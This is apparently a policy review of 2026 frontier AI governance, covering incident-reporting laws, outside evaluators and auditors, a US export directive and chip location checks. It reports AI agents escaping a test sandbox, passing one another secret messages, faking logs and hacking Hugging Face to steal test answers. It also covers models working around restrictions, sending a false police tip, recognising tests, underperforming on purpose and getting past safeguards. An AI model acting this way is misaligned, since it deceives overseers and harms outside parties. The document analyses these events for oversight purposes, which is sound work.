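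Even that test has a gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that a developer must summarise only the assessments it chooses to carry out. A developer can therefore tell the state less by examining its internal risks less thoroughly. Incident reports also contain little detail. Under the text of the law at Counsel Stack, they must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 gives the office no power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

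Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI over the summer's hacking, but no fine or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December. No penalty appears to have become public under the EU's rules for frontier models either, which the Commission had been able to enforce for only four months. OpenAI disclosed that it had reported one incident to the EU's AI Office, which does not appear to have published the report.

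### The Hugging Face attack

The incident OpenAI reported happened during a test in June and July 2026 of how well its AI agents could hack. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but according to Mission Local, the agents exploited a software flaw to get online, left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their own activity logs. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

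OpenAI made the attack public. In early August, fifteen states demanded more information, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). In their letter, which the Iowa Attorney General published, the states complained that OpenAI had never confirmed that its "secure and isolated" test environment was secure or isolated. A reader of a well-written safety framework could not spot this kind of failure.

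Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, said at the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was clearly right about most parts of the law's definition, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

It is less clear whether the incident falls under the deception category. Agents that fake their logs are deceiving their developer. The law exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it, but this was a test of hacking, so the exemption may not apply. The behaviour must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, and LawAI argues that no developer can judge that with confidence. It is also unclear whether the law applied at all, because an internal model carried out most of the attack and public data does not show whether OpenAI trained it with more than 10^26 operations.

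A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible for ordinary break-ins, where criminals attack an AI company. But here the intruders were the company's own models, which is much closer to the loss of control that the law was written to cover.

European law did better, though partly by luck. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Legislators wrote its definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems, before they added rules for models. Serious harm to property is the only listed harm that could plausibly fit the Hugging Face attack, and LawAI notes that "property" seems to mean physical objects.

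The Commission's guidelines fill the gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches. One of their examples is a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment, which implies that the model can be the attacker. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, has a similar rule, but neither document binds a court.

A second difficulty is that the Act applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI said it had never intended to release the internal model. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on July 9, during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement was enough to bring the whole incident under the duty, because the duty covers harm that a model leads to "directly or indirectly". If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument for not disclosing the incident.

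### Smaller incidents and longer delays

The law helped even less with several other cases that came to light in the following months. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a package registry for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

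Anthropic disclosed its own cases on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

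The table shows how the two laws apply to what is publicly known. The California column assumes that each model was large enough for SB 53 to cover it.

| Incident | Report due in California? | Report due to the EU's AI Office? | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May (OpenAI) | Apparently not: no injury or catastrophic damage | Arguably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Did not report it to the AI Office |
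| Australian Medicare portal, June (OpenAI) | Apparently not, for the same reason | Unclear | Has not said whether it told the AI Office |
| Hugging Face, July (OpenAI) | No, according to state officials | Probably, within five days under the Code | Told the AI Office and the public |
| False police tip, July (Anthropic) | Apparently not: the tip did not deceive Anthropic or hurt anyone | Doubtful: no security breach or serious harm | Published an account in October |

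New York's and Illinois's laws, which share California's definition and were not yet in force, would not have changed these answers.

Even a duty that covered the Medicare breach might not have helped Australia. Under SB 53 developers report to a California agency, and under the AI Act they report to European ones. Neither law requires a developer to tell a foreign government that its model has broken into that government's computers. Australia's data-breach law requires organisations that hold personal information to notify, so it is better suited to covering the victim of a break-in than the intruder.

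The police tip exposes a different weakness. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that takes two months to notice what its model did still hasn't missed it. A short deadline is much less useful unless developers also have a duty to look for incidents.

Reporting mandates of this kind are new everywhere. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted one by July 2025. Some gaps were to be expected, but SB 53 made them harder to close because it adopted the narrow starting list that Bommasani and colleagues had advised and gave no agency the power to add to it.

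### Widening the duty to report

On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a wider definition that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

LawAI proposed a list of amendments in response. Its first priority is to make certain events reportable whether or not they harm anyone: theft of unreleased weights, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, damage to critical infrastructure, and a model's circumvention of its developer's controls. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would address the problem in the police case. The duty would apply to all of a developer's general-purpose models, so nobody would need to establish whether a misbehaving model had crossed 10^26 operations.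 The Office of Emergency Services could add new kinds of incident by regulation.

LawAI also proposes letting the office investigate. It could demand records and testimony, work with outside experts to examine the systems involved, and warn other developers with the same vulnerability. Current law lets the office share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not with other developers.

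The proposal's greatest strength is that it relies on observable events rather than judgments. A company would struggle to deny that its agents broke into Hugging Face, even if it disputed that their behaviour demonstrated a higher catastrophic risk. Circumvention of controls is the category most likely to cause trouble. Most of the cases Anthropic disclosed involved a model working around some restriction, often with little effect, and developers run enormous numbers of tests. If they had to report every such event, officials could face the flood of trivial filings that Bommasani and colleagues warned about. Requiring only a brief log of minor cases, and full reports only when a model reaches outside systems or tampers with monitoring, would keep the number manageable.

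The state's own recommendations, released on November 18, go well beyond disclosure. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state instead of the companies, and mandatory independent testing. The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The announcement is a political document that spends a good deal of space on President Trump, and most of the proposals would need new legislation. Still, Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, and within a year of its taking effect he was proposing to add several powers that it had left out.

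Some of them come from Senate Bill 1047. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. With its shorter reporting deadline and outside audits, officials might well have learned more, and sooner. But its compute threshold was the same as SB 53's, so the doubt about the internal model would have remained. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode makes the more modest claim that California could have started two years ago to work out how mandatory audits should operate. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 in 2024, has since called for strengthening SB 53.

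### Is disclosure still the right place to start?

Two think-tank reports on SB 53 and its successors appeared while California was preparing its recommendations, and both still support starting with disclosure. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and credits it with holding developers to their safety commitments. The argument about speed has held up well, since someone writing a rule in early 2025 would hardly have anticipated hundreds of agents coordinating through a secret message board. The claim about commitments is less certain because nobody has yet tested in court what a framework obliges a company to do.

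The other report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), is about carrying out the law. Published by the Carnegie Endowment on November 10, it describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It treats administrators' early decisions as unusually important, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. An agency that accepts a vague framework in the first year will find it awkward to reject a similar one later.

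Singer and colleagues do not think SB 53 is enough. They want California to strengthen the organisations that test and assess models, make sure the government gets sufficient information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also think the federal government could learn from the state's experience.

The report's contributors know the subject from the inside, but some are close to the policy they are judging. The lead writer, Scott Singer, helped write the California report that proposed "trust but verify." Since finishing their work on the new report, one contributor has joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, while an adviser, Dean Ball, has moved to OpenAI. These ties do not discredit the report's argument.

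The first year's results are poor by the report's own standard. If SB 53 is meant to generate evidence, it should have generated some about the Hugging Face attack, the year's most instructive failure. Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from OpenAI's voluntary account and from outside researchers whose access OpenAI had limited. The prospect of regulation may have encouraged OpenAI to disclose what it did, but a less forthcoming company could have kept quiet.

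### What reporting changed in the chemical industry

The United States has a much longer record of relying on disclosure to control industrial pollution. In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress passed a law that makes factories report every year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each plant in the Toxics Release Inventory. The law itself sets no limit on releases.

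Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by roughly half between 1988 and 2000. There is some evidence that publicity contributed. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures appeared. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. But other environmental rules became stricter in the same period, so the whole decline cannot be attributed to disclosure.

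Part of the reported decline was also not real. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared companies' reports with data from the agency's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the monitor readings. Statistical tests also suggested inaccurate reporting for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals.

Thresholds distorted the figures too. A plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount in a year, so a plant that drops just below that amount disappears from the data even though it still pollutes. Lori Bennear, in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), estimated that this effect could explain up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. A frontier developer whose next model took slightly less than 10^26 operations to train would also disappear from California's transparency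 reports, even if the new model were more capable than the last.

Researchers could discover these problems because pollution is measured in physical units and the government had its own instruments. Frontier AI frameworks have no common unit, and companies choose both the risks they measure and the tests they use. Counts of well-defined incidents would come closest to a figure that outsiders could compare between companies and over time. But if only the developer can see what its models do, the public has no independent way to tell whether a falling count means safer models or less careful monitoring.

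## 2026: Evaluators and auditors seek access

Outsiders can check a developer's claims about a closed model only if the developer gives them access. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and before release nobody else can even send the model a question. Access is therefore a bottleneck, like the supply of advanced chips, but each developer controls access to its own models. During 2026, governments and independent testers sought earlier and more extensive access.

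An evaluator tests what a model does, for instance by asking it to break into a practice computer network. An auditor checks whether a company follows the rules that apply to it, and may never use a model.

### What each level of access can establish

An ordinary customer account lets a tester send requests and read the answers. If the model explains how to make a nerve agent, the tester has shown that the product is dangerous, but a refusal shows much less, because it may come from a filter that somebody will learn to evade. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

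Testers therefore ask for a version without the safeguards. This version shows what the model could do for someone who had evaded the safeguards or stolen the weights, and comparing it with the safeguarded version shows how much the safeguards contribute. Even then, a low score could mean that the model lacks the skill, that the tester hasn't found the right way to bring it out, or that the model failed on purpose.

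Reading a model's reasoning helps evaluators check whether it is strategically underperforming, but developers often hide some or all of this text from customers. In 2025, OpenAI gave access to GPT-5's reasoning to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of the text helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and it found many cases of the model cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" from METR also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Evaluators cannot learn everything from the reasoning alone. To find out whether training has taught a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, for example, they have to take the developer's word or see its records.

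With a copy of the weights, a tester could cheaply retrain the model to bring out hidden skills, study the activity inside the network and run experiments without the developer watching. But nobody can recall a stolen copy, so a developer that keeps its models closed has a strong reason not to share the weights. The tester can do some of the same work on the developer's machines, but the developer will be watching.

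Internal records and staff interviews let an outsider compare what a company publishes with what it knows, and they also cover unreleased models. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly.

A tester inside the company can also attack safety systems that customers never encounter. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Another did the same at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research, a safety research group. According to METR, both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A company might prefer to keep such results private, but they provide information about the months when it uses a model internally before release.

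### Government testers work by agreement

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examines models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons among the risks CAISI looks for. CAISI's British counterpart also relies on developers' consent. In late 2024 the two bodies jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that a private group lacks. But a developer can decline to take part, or hand over a model too late for thorough tests.

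Early access became more valuable in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. The restriction kept the model away from criminals, but also from the many researchers who test models once they are on sale, so the public relied more on assessments by Anthropic and the few organisations with access.

President Trump's June 2 order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework for access to models before release (Latham & Watkins, 2026). A developer can ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model" (Pillsbury, 2026). If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14 (BGR Group, 2026). The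 framework must protect confidential information and intellectual property and guard against misuse by insiders.

Thirty days is enough time to run a prepared set of hacking tests, but it leaves little time to investigate an unexpected result. The order also focuses on cyber capability, so a model that is dangerous in biology could avoid the label. Ropes & Gray (2026) nonetheless calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release.

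### The directive on Mythos and Fable

The June order ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter demanding a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed one to give any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models. The rule covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. The company said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, and it disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

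The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters obtained it. The stated concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). According to press reports, the letter was prompted by a US company that had told senior officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models.

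The legal basis was weak in places. The Commerce Department regularly sends companies private letters requiring a licence for exports to particular foreign buyers, mostly of chips and chipmaking equipment. This letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported abilities gave the second ground some factual support, but they know of no precedent for extending it to every foreigner in every country. The department had also never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had told companies in three advisory opinions since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

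The dispute was short. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on June 30 the department ended the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert. Another developer announced on June 26 that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of trusted partners. It called this a short-term step while the administration worked out a repeatable process.

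The episode set a poor example for outside testing. Read literally, the directive would have locked out the British government's testers along with everyone else's. It also attached a severe and unpredictable penalty to a bad finding. The British institute had defeated the safeguards of every system it tested. A developer that expects a worldwide shutdown whenever someone does this has good reason to be choosy about who tests its systems. In a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. Just Security similarly criticizes private, one-off orders because they leave the industry and the public guessing what the threat is and what would remove it.

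### Audits in Illinois, California and the EU

Illinois is the only state that requires audits of frontier developers. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the state's frontier AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law sets detailed requirements for the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and for publication of the report. Illinois will accept a federal standard as a substitute only if it requires audits that are at least as rigorous.

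A compliance audit has limited value when the company has written most of the rules itself. An auditor can establish whether a developer ran the tests its framework promised, which is worth knowing after the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. But a company with an undemanding framework can pass. If the auditor finds a violation, the attorney general can seek a fine, but the model stays on sale in the meantime.

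On September 9, 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws, which Mondaq (2026) describes. One of them, Assembly Bill 1405, requires anyone who carries out a covered AI audit from 2029 to register with the state. A covered audit examines the controls that a company needs in order to comply with California law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or accept a job if a financial or other interest would likely affect their judgment. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company within the past 12 months. The audit report must describe any failure to follow internal safety standards, the measures to correct it and the limits of the audit.

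Senate Bill 813 adds a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations", which must show that they know how to assess AI risks and choose suitable methods. They report each year on their methods, governance and funding sources. Neither law requires companies to buy an audit. The incentive to get one comes from litigation, because an audit under Senate Bill 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by a model. A company therefore cannot gain immunity by buying a friendly report, but a careful lawyer may also see too little benefit in commissioning a rigorous one, since a bad report could help the other side.

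Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 of September 18 brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The state must publish the criteria for the credential by May 1, 2027, and open the register of auditors the same year. Newsom also asked experts whether verifiers should work on site at frontier companies, which would replace an annual visit with something closer to bank supervision. In November the state went further and recommended mandatory independent testing.

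The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluation of the model itself, in addition to the developer's own tests, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through a full assessment. It can also do so if it searches early for evaluators, for example through a public call, and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception accounts for how few evaluators there are, but the developer judges who is qualified, so a company that would rather work alone could set strict requirements.

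| | Who chooses and pays | What becomes public | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer hires the auditor | A report on the audit | Fines, if the attorney general seeks them |
| California | Any company that wants an audit hires a registered auditor | The state's information on registered auditors | The company plans corrections; a court may consider the audit |
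| EU Code | The developer appoints the evaluator and normally bears the cost | A summary of risks and safeguards, where this helps to assess or reduce the risk | The developer reassesses the risk; the Commission can demand access or order a recall |
| US voluntary framework | The government tests, if the developer agrees | Little: by September even the framework's text was not public | No power under the order to block a release |

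In both states, and usually in the EU, the company picks the people who check it.

### METR inside Anthropic

No law required the most revealing outside review of 2026. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic plans to monitor all of its AI development and make its models harder to steal before that point. In an August risk report, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. It let METR investigate that claim for about eleven weeks, and METR published the result on November 5.

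METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models. It also saw staff survey results and figures for training compute, headcount, how much code the company produced and its spending on AI agents. METR conducted about 15 interviews, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. thezvi quotes METR's list at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

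The central measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. METR plotted Anthropic's models over time and found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models that were better than any the public had seen, so an evaluator who tested only released models would have had less evidence of the change.

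METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started it but could not easily explain why it lasted. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If a year now brings two years' worth of progress, AI would be responsible for roughly ten of the extra twelve months. Overall, METR concluded that on well-specified tasks, which a computer or another model can grade, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

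Staff surveys were much less reliable. Employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company as a whole was moving only about twice as fast, so either the employees overestimated their gains or most of the time they saved did not go into better models. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR considered the new survey answers consistent with a doubling of the company's speed but hard to interpret.

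METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The understatement need not have been deliberate, since METR's own view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it saw more data. METR ended up expecting no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but was not confident. A reader of the public report had no way to find the error, and neither would an auditor who checked only that Anthropic had published a report on time.

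METR's finding carried no automatic penalty. But within a week of the review, Anthropic changed its public position on the question METR had examined. In an amended securities filing on November 10, it stated that it had met its threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR may not have been the deciding influence, since the company was about to sell shares to the public and had already planned its own analysis.

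### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent estimate. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely, disclose that redactions existed and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on that material.

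Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were withheld because they were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is a serious safety argument, since faster progress elsewhere would add to the danger METR was measuring, but it also helps shield commercially sensitive details from disclosure. Outsiders who cannot read the redacted passages cannot judge how much of the material was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable.

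METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence could be read in more than one way and that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), a German reprint of METR's summary. By contrast, METR employee Sato wrote that the redactions in its GPT-5 evaluation had no effect on the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also reported that, with noted exceptions, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

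A regulator could read outside reviews that are withheld from the public. thezvi passes on a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would be a clumsy way to obtain one report, but it would not require publishing the company's methods. A standing duty to give a government office the full text of outside reviews would be more predictable, provided the office could keep the reviews secure and had staff who understood them.

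Anthropic has since offered METR better terms. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees would have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish assessments without prior approval. Permitted redactions include customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. The November report came out later but belonged to an older, separate project, so it does not show how the new terms work, including whether METR can publish material that Anthropic would previously have redacted.

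### Independence, staff and security

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations, although they give it access and free use of their models. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Unlike an ordinary auditor, METR has no client fees to lose, but it still needs a company's permission to come back. A company that dislikes a review can choose a more lenient evaluator next time, or none. An auditor hired under the Illinois law will depend on the company for both permission and pay. Illinois and California screen for conflicts of interest, which helps with shareholdings and recent employment but doesn't address an auditor's wish to keep a customer. Having a regulator assign auditors, or requiring its approval to dismiss them, would do more to protect their independence.

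Finding enough evaluators and auditors would be difficult under any system. An evaluator of frontier models has to understand how developers train them, and often also virology or computer security, and the developers hire people with the same skills. One organization, METR, has reviewed models or safety systems at several of the largest companies and has also helped the EU's AI Office. California will accept some licensed accountants under its audit rules. Accountants know how to establish whether a company followed a procedure, but they would have much more trouble judging whether a biology test was hard enough to reveal a dangerous skill. An audit led by accountants should therefore not be treated as an evaluation.

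Each outsider with deep access also gives thieves another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with customer-level access has little worth stealing, but one that held unreleased weights or the unredacted November report would need security close to a developer's. Such security is expensive for a nonprofit, which is a reason to test on the developer's premises instead, although the developer can more easily see what the testers are doing there.

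### Models that recognise a test

Even generous access may mislead evaluators if a model behaves differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that recognises a test might answer honestly only during an honesty test, or hold back during a hacking test. In either case, a tester with an ordinary account sees only a good result.

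Reading a model's reasoning can show that it suspects a test, as long as models still write down such suspicions. Developers can also make tests more realistic, but a convincing imitation of a company's network takes work to build, and a model may learn to recognize that too. Records of real use avoid the problem because nobody staged the situation. A tester could compare how often a model works around restrictions in evaluations and in the company's daily work. If the rates differed greatly, the tester would have reason to doubt every other test result.

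That comparison is reliable only if the logs are accurate, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had faked parts of theirs. In October METR warned that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour and argued that developers should protect logging tools as security-critical infrastructure. An evaluator would have to check whether the models could alter such records before relying on them.

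## 2025 and 2026: Checking where advanced chips are

The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 worked mainly at the point of sale. A seller had to know its buyer and get a licence for certain destinations, but the first buyer often resells the chips. Nvidia sells some chips directly, while others pass through server builders, distributors and a wide network of small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they know it intends to divert the chips. They must look into warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning about a diversion. US law also applies to foreign resellers, but American officials usually need another government's help to see a reseller's records or visit its warehouse. By 2025 there was a lot of evidence that chips sold lawfully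 in other countries had ended up in China, and Congress began to consider making chipmakers check on their chips after the sale.

### How many chips reached China

Nobody has a count of the advanced chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate, puts their combined computing capacity at that of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the upper figure would be most of it.

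Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and blended the results. It first added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up, assuming that roughly a quarter of all diversion had come to light, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the likely number of sellers in China's grey market by the likely sales of each, and gave 700,000.

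Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of the capacity on the list: the server prosecution described below and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports, while Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and that the company says it complies with export law. The assumed detection rate is even less certain. Epoch AI used a range of 10 to 80 percent and concedes that the evidence is not enough to settle the figure.

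Earlier estimates are lower but compatible. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) drew partly on 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces, and called their stock figures patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI borrowed part of its grey-market model from CNAS, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker confirmation than it appears.

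Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, so the gap supports the other evidence but would prove little alone.

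Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Infobae reports that in October 2026 the company called the known diversion insignificant compared with the capacity China already had. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's list, in which the public allegations alone amount to about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself.

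### The prosecutions

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The indictment alleges that "massive quantities" of the servers were diverted over the whole period, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025, but not that all of them reached China.

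The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when the charges became public. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes that the company is not a defendant.

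Other cases are much smaller. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips and ship them through Thailand. Prosecutors in Florida charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals over Nvidia processors, according to the department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

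Prosecution may deter future smugglers, but it happens late. In the server case, prosecutors filed charges ten months after the $510 million shipments, long enough to train several models. Supporters of location checks want to learn within days or weeks that a chip has moved.

### How a timed response limits a chip's location

The leading proposal needs no satellite receiver, which would work badly inside a data centre and can be fed false signals. It relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, set out the idea, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version with several servers. A check has five steps:

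1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret key, which stays inside the chip. Recent AI chips already have such keys to prove that they are genuine.
2. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
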